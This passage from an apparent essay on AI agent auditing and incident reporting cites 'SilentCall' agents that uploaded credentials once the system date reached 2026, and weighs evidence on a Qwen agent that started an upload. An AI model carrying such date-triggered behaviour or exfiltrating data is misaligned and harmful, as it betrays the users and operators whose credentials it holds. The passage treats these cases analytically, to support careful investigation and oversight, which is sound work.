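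The statement also becomes outdated, because the agent's behavior can change with new weights, tools or instructions, or on a particular date. The *SilentCall* agents, which uploaded credentials once the system date reached 2026, would have passed an ordinary audit in December 2025.

A report of a problem needs the same care. Wes separates four questions about the Qwen incident: whether the agent started an upload, where it was sending the data, whether any data arrived and whether anyone intended it. Cohere's recording is evidence that the agent started an upload. It also shows a Beijing address, although the replays produced many others. There is no evidence that any data arrived or that anyone planned the attempt.

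An operator can act before settling all four. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model during the investigation because it attempted an unsafe action, whatever the cause. Accusing Alibaba of planting a backdoor would require evidence that neither Cohere nor Check Point has produced.
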